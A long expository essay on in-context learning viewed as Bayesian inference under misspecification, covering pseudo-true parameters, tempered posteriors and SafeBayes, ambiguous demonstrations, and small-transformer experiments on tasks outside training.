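Econometricians distinguish between true and pseudo-true parameters. The true parameter is the quantity a researcher wants to know, such as the average effect of a treatment. The pseudo-true parameter is the value at which a misspecified model best fits the data. With enough data, estimates converge on the pseudo-true value. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) stress in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* that this value may differ from the true one. For a prompt, the intended task corresponds to the true parameter, and the KL-nearest hypothesis corresponds to the pseudo-true one.

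The best fit depends on which cases the data contain. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, a researcher fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of some outcome, but the real relationship has another shape, so the curve can't match the observed probabilities everywhere. One common choice of weights makes the curve fit best at the values that occur most often, even if the researcher wants predictions for other values.

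The same thing can happen with demonstrations. An author wants a model to sort a company's emails into "urgent" and "routine". Angry complaints are urgent, and so are reports that a product is dangerous, even calm ones. Suppose the model's hypothesis space lacks this combined rule but contains two simpler ones. Tone marks angry emails as urgent, and Danger marks reports of danger as urgent. To keep the arithmetic simple, no angry email reports a danger.

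| Kind of email | Share of emails | Intended label | Tone | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no danger | 80% | routine | routine | routine |
| Angry, no danger | 18% | urgent | urgent | routine |
| Calm, reports a danger | 2% | urgent | routine | urgent |

If each rule gives its own label a probability of 0.9, an angry email labelled "urgent" multiplies the odds of Tone over Danger by nine, and a calm report of danger divides them by nine. A typical random sample of 50 emails contains nine of the first kind and one of the second, so from equal weights the odds in favour of Tone are 9⁸, or about 43 million to one. The model will then match the author's labels on 98% of emails but miss every calm report of danger. If overlooking a danger is a hundred times as harmful as overlooking a complaint, Tone's errors do 2,000 units of harm per thousand emails and Danger's do 180. Tone is the KL-nearest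 rule but by far the worse of the two for the company, and a longer random sample only increases the weight the model gives it.

The author's choice of demonstrations can change which mistake the model makes, but no choice leads it to the intended rule. With 25 ordinary emails, 10 angry ones and 15 reports of danger, the odds favour Danger by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to one, so the model now catches the dangerous products and misses the angry customers.

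KL divergence also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a vague hypothesis can score better than a mostly correct one. A rule that agrees with the author on 85% of cases, but gives a probability of only one in a thousand to the label it rejects, has an average loss of 1.04 nats per case, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Given enough demonstrations, a Bayesian learner with only these two hypotheses would converge on random guessing.

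A Bayesian learner need not become certain of the pseudo-true value. Andrews and colleagues consider learners who know the distribution of the data exactly and have a prior over how far their model might be wrong. Within the class of priors they study, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if the model's error is negligible under the prior, and small changes to the prior can prevent this concentration. The learner in the coin example becomes certain for a similar reason, since it gives no weight to the possibility that both hypotheses are wrong. For learners who allow for error, they derive intervals for the true parameter that are centred on the pseudo-true value and widen as the model's fit gets worse.

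### Why Bayes' rule misses a good mixture

However, it may not matter that the intended task is missing if a mixture of familiar tasks can reproduce the author's data. The model's answer is an average over hypotheses, and an average can be right even when every hypothesis in it is wrong. For the coin that lands heads 55% of the time, a weight of 65% on the 2/3 hypothesis and 35% on the 1/3 hypothesis predicts heads with probability exactly 0.55. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) calls this situation "convex recovery".

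The objection is correct about mixtures, but Bayes' rule doesn't look for the best one. McLatchie and colleagues show why by writing the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all ways Q of distributing weight over the hypotheses, the Bayesian posterior minimises

average over Q of [−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/n

The first term is the average of the hypotheses' separate losses, which is lowest when all the weight is on the hypothesis with the smallest loss. The second term keeps Q close to the prior and matters less as n grows. In the coin example, the 65/35 split has an average excess loss of 0.054 nats per flip, while putting all the weight on 2/3 gives 0.029, so Bayes' rule moves the weight to 2/3. The split's combined prediction has an excess loss of zero, but the formula doesn't include that quantity.

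A posterior weight of 65% on 2/3 means a 65% chance that a single coin with that rate produced the whole sequence. Choosing between two coins afresh before each flip is a different hypothesis, equivalent to a single coin with a rate of 0.55. The learner's space doesn't contain this hypothesis; if it did, the learner would find it. More generally, if a hypothesis space is closed under mixing, the best mixture is itself a hypothesis, and the usual theorems show that the learner will find it. A language model might therefore do better if its training had included documents that switched tasks from one item to the next, as well as documents that kept to one task throughout.

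Shalizi notes that a mixture's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a term for how much their predictions differ, so keeping several hypotheses that make different mistakes can help. Bayesian updating tends to remove this diversity as evidence accumulates.

McLatchie and colleagues propose a different posterior that minimises the loss of the averaged prediction. They prove that, with enough data, it predicts better than the Bayesian posterior whenever some mixture of hypotheses predicts better than any one of them, and about as well when one hypothesis is correct. In one test, a regression coefficient was +2 or −2 at random for each observation, while the model assumed a single fixed value. The new posterior could represent both values, unlike a more conventional generalised Bayesian posterior. However, there is no simple rule for updating the new posterior when another observation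 arrives.

None of this shows what a trained network does, because prompts like these are so improbable under the training distribution that, as Huszár points out, training barely determines the response.

Even the best mixture may not produce the intended task. In the email example, any mixture of Tone and Danger gives "urgent" one probability for an angry complaint and another for a calm report of danger, and the two add up to one. They can't both exceed one half, so a model that outputs the more probable label will never mark both as urgent. For a random sample of emails, the best mixture is Tone alone. For the author's chosen sample of 50, the best mixture gives "urgent" a probability of 40% for the complaints and 60% for the reports of danger. Those probabilities minimise the average log loss, but the model would still label every angry complaint "routine".

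## Tempered posteriors and what they can repair

A Bayesian learner can become almost certain of a wrong hypothesis, so statisticians have tried making each observation count for less. They raise the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior:

p_η(task | context) ∝ p(task) × p(context | task)^η

The result is a tempered posterior. For two tasks A and B, the log odds are

log [p_η(A | context) / p_η(B | context)] = log [p(A) / p(B)] + η × log [p(context | A) / p(context | B)]

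At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever the evidence. Values between 0 and 1 shrink the log-likelihood ratio, as a low efficiency K does in Arora and colleagues' learning curve. They fitted K to describe models, not to improve them.

### Cold posteriors and sampling temperature

A cold posterior instead uses a power above one, which sharpens the posterior. The term comes from research on Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights and often predict better when that distribution is sharpened. Strictly, a cold posterior applies the power to both the likelihood and the prior, while a tempered one applies it only to the likelihood (Pitas and Arbel, 2023, *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*). Pitas and Arbel found that the coldest setting nearly always gave the best accuracy on four image datasets. Zhang (2024),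 in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, shows that cooling helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it follows the training data too loosely. These results concern a network's weights, so they are at most indirect evidence about how a trained model weighs the tasks in a prompt.

A language model's sampling temperature acts later, on the finished prediction. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales. This makes the output more or less random but never changes which word is most probable. In the Reverse and Report example, four demonstrations raised the probability of "negative" for a glowing review to 79%. A sampling temperature of 2 lowers this to 66%, so "negative" is still the more probable answer. Tempering the posterior with η = 1/2 instead makes the four demonstrations count as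 two, and the probability of "negative" drops to 16%.

### A posterior that prefers complex models

Much of the case for tempering rests on a regression experiment in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Grünwald and van Ommen generated an outcome that depends on four input variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1, plus noise. The learner compared models that use the first p of 50 available inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, with a prior that favours small p. All these models assume that the noise has the same variance at every point, but a coin toss decided whether each point would be noisy, with a noise variance of 1/20, or "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero.

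The KL-nearest hypothesis here is the one a researcher would want. It has the right four inputs, the right coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, which is the average over both kinds of point. The four-input model also started with a non-negligible share of the prior weight, about 3%. Yet as data arrived, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs. Over roughly the first 100 points, the learner's squared error was about three times that of the best model. The learner recovered in larger samples, but much more slowly when there were 100 inputs to choose from, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many it would never recover. When the noise really was constant, ordinary Bayes did very well with either number of inputs.

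The easy points caused the problem, even though the right coefficients fit every one of them perfectly. In a variant with polynomial curves and 100 points, a learner given only the noisy half of the data predicted well, but one given all of it predicted badly.

The explanation is that Bayes' rule gives a family of hypotheses, such as all the models with 50 inputs, more weight when the average of its members' predictions forecasts each new point well. With 50 coefficients and a few dozen points, many settings of the coefficients are still plausible. They nearly agree at the easy points, where all the inputs are zero, and disagree elsewhere. Their average can therefore be confident at the easy points and less certain at the noisy ones, which matches the real data, even though each member assumes the same noise everywhere. This lowers the log loss at the easy points by more than the wrong coefficients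 raise it at the noisy ones. The average then has a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, so the complex family gains weight.

The posterior is a mixture here only because there is not yet enough data to determine the 50 coefficients. The advantage disappears once there is, which took about 100 data points in a sample run.

Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect "hypercompression", because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. It would be almost impossible if the learner's assumptions were right, because the chance of the averaged prediction beating the true hypothesis by K nats in total would then be at most e^(−K). At around 90 data points, the averaged prediction led the best hypothesis by more than 30 nats, which would have a chance of less than one in ten trillion under those assumptions.

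Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Grünwald and van Ommen themselves say that someone who only wants a low log loss should keep the ordinary posterior. But people who write prompts usually want the model to find the right rule, and the ordinary posterior did badly at that.

### How SafeBayes chooses the power

Their remedy, the SafeBayes algorithm, chooses η from the data. It tries a series of values of η from 1 down to 1/256 and goes through the data in order for each one. Before each new point, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points. It then averages the hypotheses' individual log losses on the new point, weighted by that posterior. After the last point, it picks the η with the smallest total loss.

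SafeBayes scores each power by the average of the hypotheses' separate losses, rather than by the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.69 nats, but the average of their separate losses is 1.20 nats. The averaged prediction's loss is 0.51 nats lower because the hypotheses disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing the power by this lower loss tends to select powers near 1, so it doesn't repair the posterior.

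A lower power also shrinks the bonus in the posterior itself. At η = 0.4, the same two hypotheses give their family a bonus of only 0.23 nats, so complex families lose much of their advantage and the prior's preference for simple models has more influence. In the main experiment, SafeBayes usually chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well even in small samples. It needed about twice as many points as it did with constant noise, which is reasonable when half of the points are identical. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

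An earlier theorem of Grünwald's supports the method. It shows that the SafeBayes posterior, averaged over all sample sizes so far, concentrates on the KL-nearest hypothesis if the likelihood ratios between hypotheses are bounded and the prior gives enough weight to that hypothesis's neighbourhood. Concentrating on the KL-nearest hypothesis was enough in the regression experiment because that hypothesis had the right coefficients.

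### What the power leaves unchanged

Multiplying every log-likelihood by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the KL-nearest hypothesis is the same at every power. For the coin that lands heads 55% of the time, η = 0.1 still favours the wrong hypothesis, 2/3, but the typical odds for it take 1,000 flips to reach a thousand to one, instead of 100.

Tempering helps for a while. After 100 flips, the tempered learner's typical odds are only two to one, so it predicts heads with a probability of 0.556, almost exactly right. But more flips push the prediction towards 0.667. A test that stopped at 100 flips would therefore suggest that tempering had worked, although the benefit is gone by 1,000.

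Tempering also reduces false confidence. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, η = 0.1 cuts the chance of being at least 94% sure of either hypothesis from 92% to 22%. The chance rises to 70% after 10,000 flips, because a fixed power slows the growth of the log odds but doesn't stop it.

In the email example, the odds in favour of Tone after 50 typical emails are 43 million to one. The same power cuts them to about six to one, a much more reasonable level of confidence, but the model still labels every calm report of danger "routine".

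### Why the power matters less in large samples

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that the choice of a fixed power eventually makes almost no difference to predictions, because they approach those of the best-fitting hypothesis as the posterior concentrates. In one simulation, they estimated the mean of bell-shaped data with powers from 0.01 to 100. Accuracy was nearly the same for all powers above a threshold, which fell roughly as 1/√n. They found the same pattern in a misspecified regression.

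The theorem is consistent with the gains from SafeBayes because it assumes that the posterior has concentrated around a single best hypothesis. It also assumes that hypotheses close to the best one make similar predictions, and that the power stays within fixed bounds or shrinks slowly. SafeBayes helped most before the posterior had concentrated, when the learner had 50 coefficients to estimate and fewer than about 100 data points. McLatchie and colleagues accept that tempering can improve predictions in small samples, and Grünwald and van Ommen's ordinary learner recovered in large ones.

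The misspecified regression in the 2024 paper was also a milder test than the earlier experiment. About half of the outcomes were nearly noiseless in both, but the 2024 regression had only five coefficients and a fixed noise variance of 1. Grünwald and van Ommen found that a fixed variance permits hypercompression only if it is far below the best-fitting value, and the variance of 1 was above that value. The result therefore doesn't show that tempering is useless in the harder case.

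Even in small samples, a low power doesn't always help. McLatchie and colleagues give an example in which low powers predict much better than Bayes' rule, but the prior in that example is centred on the true value, so the learner benefits from relying on it. If the prior strongly disfavours the intended task, a low power keeps the learner close to a bad prior.

Some methods avoid concentration altogether by lowering the power as data arrive. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior uses η = α/(α + n), where the analyst chooses the constant α. The total evidence then never counts for more than α observations, however large n becomes. With α = 10, the learner of the 55% coin would stay at typical odds of about two to one and keep its nearly correct prediction. But the same cap would prevent a learner from overcoming million-to-one odds with demonstrations that are each twice as probable under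 the intended task, because that takes 20 demonstrations at full weight.

### Comparing ways to choose the power

Wu and Martin (2020) tested SafeBayes against three other methods in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. They mainly measured coverage, or how often a 95% interval from the tempered posterior contained the value it was meant to estimate. In linear regressions with mildly uneven noise and 100 to 400 points, all four methods did well. When the noise was very uneven, the only method to reach 95% was a calibration algorithm that resamples the data many times and adjusts the power until the intervals have the desired coverage. The errors of the central estimates hardly differed between methods, which suggests that the power mostly affects the width of the intervals rather than their centre.

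In a harder test, on medical treatment, Wu and Martin estimated how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient is likely to report feeling better. They fitted an S-shaped curve of the wrong form. All four methods performed poorly when the curve was severely wrong. They performed reasonably when it was mildly wrong, though coverage fell as the sample grew. Wu and Martin got 95% coverage by dropping the curve, scoring each candidate threshold by how often it misclassified patients, and then calibrating the power. SafeBayes still set the power too high with this score, so both the score and the calibration mattered.

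Later work has not settled on one method for choosing the power. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated regressions in which the learner lacked an important variable. As the sample size n grew from 100 to 5,000, the power from SafeBayes approached a constant, while the power from one form of cross-validation shrank roughly as 1/n. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, in a standard linear model with known noise, one proposed check gives the same result at every power, so it can't be used to choose one. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a simple formula that tends to improve coverage. However, Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty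 about every parameter at once.

### Which faults a power can correct

Tempering works best when the learner has the right hypotheses but misjudges the strength of its evidence. In Wu and Martin's simplest example, the learner assumes the wrong variance for bell-shaped noise. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, every observation counts four times as much as it should, and η = 1/4 corrects this exactly. If a prompt contains each demonstration ten times and the learner treats the copies as independent, η = 0.1 corrects the error.

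A learner that gives its evidence too little weight needs to raise the likelihood to a power above 1. For the model that expected too many mislabelled reviews, a power of about 3.7 would be right, but SafeBayes would not find it because it searches only powers up to 1. If the model treats an instruction as evidence for the wrong task, no positive power can reverse that.

When the intended task has a low prior, a power below one increases the number of demonstrations needed to overcome it. Overcoming million-to-one odds took 20 demonstrations, but would take 200 at η = 0.1. A task missing from the hypothesis space has zero posterior weight at every power. The regression experiment doesn't contradict this, because the right coefficients were in its hypothesis space from the start.

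## Context that fits more than one task

A learner can have the intended task in its hypothesis space, weigh its evidence correctly, and still settle on the wrong task, because the context may fit both tasks equally well. Premise 2 of the argument for convergence rules this out by requiring the intended task to be identifiable, meaning that every rival task gives a different probability distribution over the kind of context the author supplies. The KL divergence between the intended task and each rival is then above zero.

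Suppose an author wants a model to count the legs visible in photographs of birds. Call this task Count. A rival task, Recall, is to recognise the bird and give the usual number of legs for its kind. As Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the two procedures agree on an ordinary two-legged peacock and disagree on a three-legged one. An ordinary bird with the label "2" is therefore equally probable under both tasks, and each such photograph multiplies the odds by one:

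p(Count | context) / p(Recall | context) = [p(Count) / p(Recall)] × 1 × 1 × … × 1

If the odds start at a thousand to one against Count, they stay there no matter how many such photographs the context contains, because the KL divergence between the two tasks is zero on them.

The model can even become surer of the wrong task. Suppose its prior is 50% on Recall, 0.05% on Count and the rest on unrelated tasks, such as naming the bird's colour. The photographs rule out the unrelated tasks, and Recall and Count share the freed probability in their original proportions. Recall ends up at 99.9%, although the prompt contains no evidence against Count.

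A photograph of a three-legged bird labeled "3" distinguishes Count from Recall. If labels are never wrong, one such photograph rules out Recall. If one label in a hundred is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over ten other numbers, the label "3" has a probability of 0.99 under Count and 0.001 under Recall. The photograph then multiplies the odds in favor of Count by 990, which makes the two tasks about equally probable. A second such photograph raises those odds to 980 to 1.

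None of this matters if every bird the author asks about has two legs, since doing either task gives the right answer. But for the same reason, a test on ordinary birds can't show which task the model is doing. *CounterCount* (2026) makes this point about image models in general and recommends testing them on pairs of ordinary and altered pictures.

### Which examples to add

The author's choice of examples therefore matters more than their number. If one photograph in a thousand shows an unusual number of legs, a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none. An author who has thought of Recall can include such a photograph deliberately. Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary and altered pictures in their demonstrations, which made large models much more accurate on the altered ones.

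Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, varied the share of useful examples. Their tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication on the numbers 0 to 16, with results wrapping round after 16. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three, so a prompt made only of that pair provides no evidence about which task is intended, however long it is. Some other pairs give a different answer under each task. With one label in twenty wrong, the evidence against each unintended task averages 5.41 nats per demonstration if every pair gives three different answers, and a quarter of that if only a quarter of the pairs do.

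They also trained small transformers to infer the operation. The average error was 18% with four demonstrations that all separated the tasks, and 29% with sixteen demonstrations of which about a quarter did. Chance explains some of the gap, because a random sixteen may include fewer than four that separate the tasks, but the twelve extra examples didn't help.

Their tests on two Qwen3 language models support the same conclusion. They ran the test with countries and sports, and another that paired companies with people such as their founders. In both tests and for both models, two distinctive demonstrations did better than eight ambiguous ones, by 1 to 29 percentage points. For the larger model, going from two ambiguous demonstrations to eight lowered accuracy by about six percentage points in each test.

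Once a prompt writer notices that the examples also fit another task, it is often easy to find one that fits only the intended task. Tong and colleagues note that "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", while "Australia → Sydney" fits only "largest city". A prompt writer who wants capitals could use "Australia → Canberra" instead.

### Early experiments on ambiguous demonstrations

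In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which task models perform when the prompt fits more than one. They gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts with sixteen demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every review labeled "1" might be a positive film review and every review labeled "0" a negative restaurant review. They then tested the models on 1,200 items where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

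The model's prior determined which feature it followed, and further training could reverse that preference. For pairs of sentences, the standard label was whether one sentence implied the other, and the alternatives were features such as length or shared words. The original GPT-3 followed the alternative feature on 68% of test items, and the instruction-tuned version on 34%. On reviews, both versions strongly preferred sentiment to most other features.

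Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the other feature. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned version followed the intended feature when sentiment conflicted with it.

| Intended feature | Ambiguous prompt | Eight separating demonstrations | Instruction | Descriptive labels | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% |
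| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | about 15% | 3.4% | 49.5% |

Replacing half of the ambiguous demonstrations with eight that fit only the intended task was enough to make each task identifiable. This led the model to the intended task when it depended on the type of review, but made almost no difference when it depended on punctuation. Ambiguity therefore doesn't explain the failure on punctuation. The task's prior may have been too low for eight examples to overcome, or the model may have updated too little. The model may also have had trouble detecting the feature, which Si and colleagues suspect happens with some features unrelated to meaning.

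*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used features that were easier to detect. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" has an animal subject and an outdoor location, and either could determine whether its label is X or Y. When there were two examples that fit both readings and the instruction didn't name the category, people and the better models scored about 50% on most tasks. The exception was a task about negation, where people scored 100%. Their prior happened to match the intended task, and it would have misled them if the intended task had depended on the other feature.

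In a second experiment, the two features varied independently over twenty examples. Each example after the first had an even chance of distinguishing the tasks, so an ideal learner would have only a one-in-sixteen chance of still being unsure after five examples. The best model, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, did better than the human participants but considerably worse than the ideal learner.

Tamkin and colleagues trained the skill into the original GPT-3 by fine-tuning it on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. It then did as well as the instruction-tuned version on the two tasks they had held back. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous prompts produced no improvement.

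They also tried a more practical case, in which two demonstrations showed commands that created online storage in Japan for customers with Japanese names. For customers with other names, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose a new one, depending partly on the name's apparent origin. Adding a third demonstration, with a name of the same origin as the next customer's, made the model's choice almost perfectly consistent.

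Nobody seems to have rerun either study on current models, so the percentages mainly describe older ones. Examples that separate the possible tasks also helped most in the Qwen3 tests, which are the closest recent equivalent.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

Ambiguity would do less harm if models asked for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the question itself, the models nearly always answered, and even the Claude models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

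The first result partly reflects a tendency to call questions ambiguous, since most models were noticeably worse at recognising clear ones. The more relevant result here is that adding Wikipedia passages improved the answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. A passage about one film of *Annie* doesn't show which film the user meant, yet the models seemed to respond as if such passages made the question answerable.

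Reasoning before answering hasn't solved the problem either. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on problems that included school mathematics questions with a necessary quantity removed. The models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their written reasoning but often went on to answer anyway, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. Versions of the same models without the reasoning training were better at declining to answer. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average after fine-tuning that rewarded the models for stopping once they had settled whether information was missing.

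*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents often acted even when the task description was just "xxxx". Some did so after acknowledging in their reasoning that they had no task. A prompt writer therefore can't take a confident answer as evidence that the prompt was clear.

### Rules that may not apply to the query

Demonstrations can make a rule completely clear but leave it unclear whether the user wants the model to apply it to the next question. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 test items with this ambiguity, using false theories from seven subjects. In one item, a user claims to have developed a new mechanics in which force is mass times final velocity divided by time. Three demonstrations follow this formula. The prompt then asks for the "actual average net force" on a 4-kilogram object that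 speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's formula gives 24 newtons, and ordinary physics gives 8.

This prompt can be read in two ways. The user may want the formula applied throughout, or the demonstrations may illustrate the formula while the question is about real physics. The three demonstrations are equally probable under either reading, so only the wording around them, and not thirty more demonstrations, can show which one is intended.

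Li and colleagues count the real-world answer as correct. Among answers that matched either the theory or reality, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real-world answer 55% of the time. The other five leading models they tested ranged from 45% for Kimi K3 to 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model was much better than the 0.6-billion one at ordinary in-context learning but gave the real-world answer slightly less often, at 24% against 28%. Removing the demonstrations raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 30 points on average, while removing the user's statement of the theory raised them by 8.

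These scores probably overstate how badly the models reason. In the mechanics item, the user defines the new quantity as the object's "actual average net force", the same phrase the question uses, so it is defensible to think the user wants 24. Demonstrations and queries usually follow the same rule, and a model that relies on this pattern will answer 24 unless the wording clearly indicates otherwise.

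Training can change that expectation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of prompts, some where the demonstrated rule applied and some where it didn't, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 21% to 43%. Symbol Tuning, an existing method that uses arbitrary labels to teach models to rely on demonstrations, lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 24% to 8%.

### When a sentence is enough

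One could argue that this is a reason to write instructions. "Count the legs you can see, even if the number is unusual" is shorter than a set of photographs and may provide as much evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, one instruction had as much effect as eight separating demonstrations when the task was to classify the type of review.

This works when the sentence mentions how the tasks differ and the model interprets the words as the writer does. "How many legs does this bird have?" doesn't meet the first condition because it suits Recall as well as Count. Tong and colleagues give examples that don't meet the second. In Indian English, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers", but a model trained on a lot of code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. "Bias" can mean a constant in a regression or unfairness towards a group. An instruction with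 this problem can favour the wrong task, and demonstrating the right one may be the quickest way to correct the model.

Repeating an unclear sentence is unlikely to help, because a copy adds no evidence. Tong and colleagues tested this on small transformers, using demonstrations that fitted every task so only the instructions were informative. When the training prompts contained both copied and independently chosen instructions, the number of different instructions affected the networks' responses, but the number of copies had no detectable effect.

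The harder problem is that the person writing the prompt must think of the rival task before they can exclude it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for code to remove duplicates from a list and may not realise that the order of the remaining items is unspecified. Examples won't reveal the gap either if their lists are already sorted, because keeping the order and sorting the items give the same result.

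A clarifying question from the model could reveal that the context fits more than one task. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude received building instructions that sometimes omitted a colour or a number, such as a request to put two blocks on top of a yellow one without naming their colour. The models asked 168 clarifying questions, and all but four were about the missing detail.

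## Small transformers given tasks outside their training

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text or measure the prior weight of each one. Researchers therefore train small transformers on tasks they generate themselves, so they know which tasks the network saw and how often. They can then compute the answer that Bayes' rule gives for a prompt and compare it with the network's answer.

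One might expect a well-trained network to agree with Bayes' rule on every prompt, but training guarantees much less. Let p(· | z) be the exact Bayesian prediction after context z, and q(· | z) the network's. The network's expected training loss is

loss(q) = loss(p) + Σ P(z) × KL(p(· | z) ‖ q(· | z))

where P(z) is the probability of context z in training. If P(z) = 0, the context adds nothing to the sum, so the network's answer to it has no effect on the loss. Tong and colleagues make this point in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* and add that smoothness doesn't settle the answer either. They construct a smooth function that equals zero at every one of a finite set of training inputs and one at some new input. Adding a large multiple of it to a network's output would leave every training answer unchanged and could completely change the new one. What a network does there depends on its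 architecture and on the course of its training, so people have to find out by experiment.

### A finite list of regression tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a vector w of eight numbers. An example is an input x, also eight numbers, and a target y = w·x plus random noise with variance 0.25. The network reads up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each target from its input and the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed list of M task vectors from a bell-shaped distribution and trained only on those, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They then tested the network on new vectors from the same distribution.

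They compared the network with two ideal learners. One has the list as its hypothesis space, so a new vector has no prior weight. It predicts with a weighted average of the listed vectors:

ŵ = Σ aᵢwᵢ, with aᵢ ∝ exp[−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ so far) / 2σ²]

where σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor has a lower training loss, so training should push the network towards this learner. The other ideal learner uses ridge regression, which is what Bayes' rule gives when the prior covers every vector in the bell-shaped distribution:

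ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero and has less effect as examples accumulate.

Suppose there is a single input, the list contains the slopes 1 and −1, and the prompt comes from a slope of 0.5. With noise of the same variance, each example adds four nats on average to the log odds of 1 over −1. The list-based learner is soon nearly certain that the slope is 1, and its squared error stays at about 0.25. Ridge regression gets closer to 0.5 as the prompt grows, and after 16 examples its expected squared error is about 0.02.

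With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer behaved like the list-based learner. It was close to optimal on listed tasks and did badly on new ones. With longer lists, it increasingly outperformed the list-based learner on new tasks, but its training loss was higher than it could have been.

Training on more data without lengthening the list of tasks should make a network more like the list-based learner, since matching that learner lowers the training loss. It did so for lists of up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384). Surprisingly, with 2¹⁵ or more tasks, extra training made the network more like ridge regression instead, and it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

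Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is right if the prior covers only the training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, under a wider prior. In effect, the network's hypothesis space came to include tasks it had never seen. Premise 1 of the argument for convergence can therefore hold for a task absent from the training data.

To test whether the network just needed more training to learn the list, they trained a smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for four times as long. The threshold didn't move. With fewer tasks than the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, while with more tasks it kept approaching it. These runs were finite, so they can't rule out a change much later.

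The network may instead have remembered the list imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector in the list-based learner's prior with a small bell-shaped distribution around it, using the width that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate list lengths, the transformer still did better than this learner.

The network also didn't need a list long enough to cover the space of tasks. As the number of inputs rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ tasks, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A preference for simple solutions may explain this, since at 2¹⁵ tasks the list-based learner has to store 262,144 numbers that ridge regression doesn't need. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold, which fits this explanation, but it also made the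 predictions less accurate.

### Functions of another kind

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training list. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* that such tasks are only mildly new. They trained transformers from scratch on one family of functions of 20 inputs and tested them on others. The families were linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and small neural networks with one hidden layer.

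Each transformer reached almost zero error on new functions from the family it was trained on. On another family, its error approached that of a model from the trained family fitted directly to the examples in the prompt. A transformer trained on linear functions and shown quadratic examples therefore did about as well as a linear fit. That fit is useless here because the inputs are symmetric around zero, so each input is uncorrelated with its square and the best linear fit gives every input a weight of zero. More examples only bring the fit closer to predicting zero every time.

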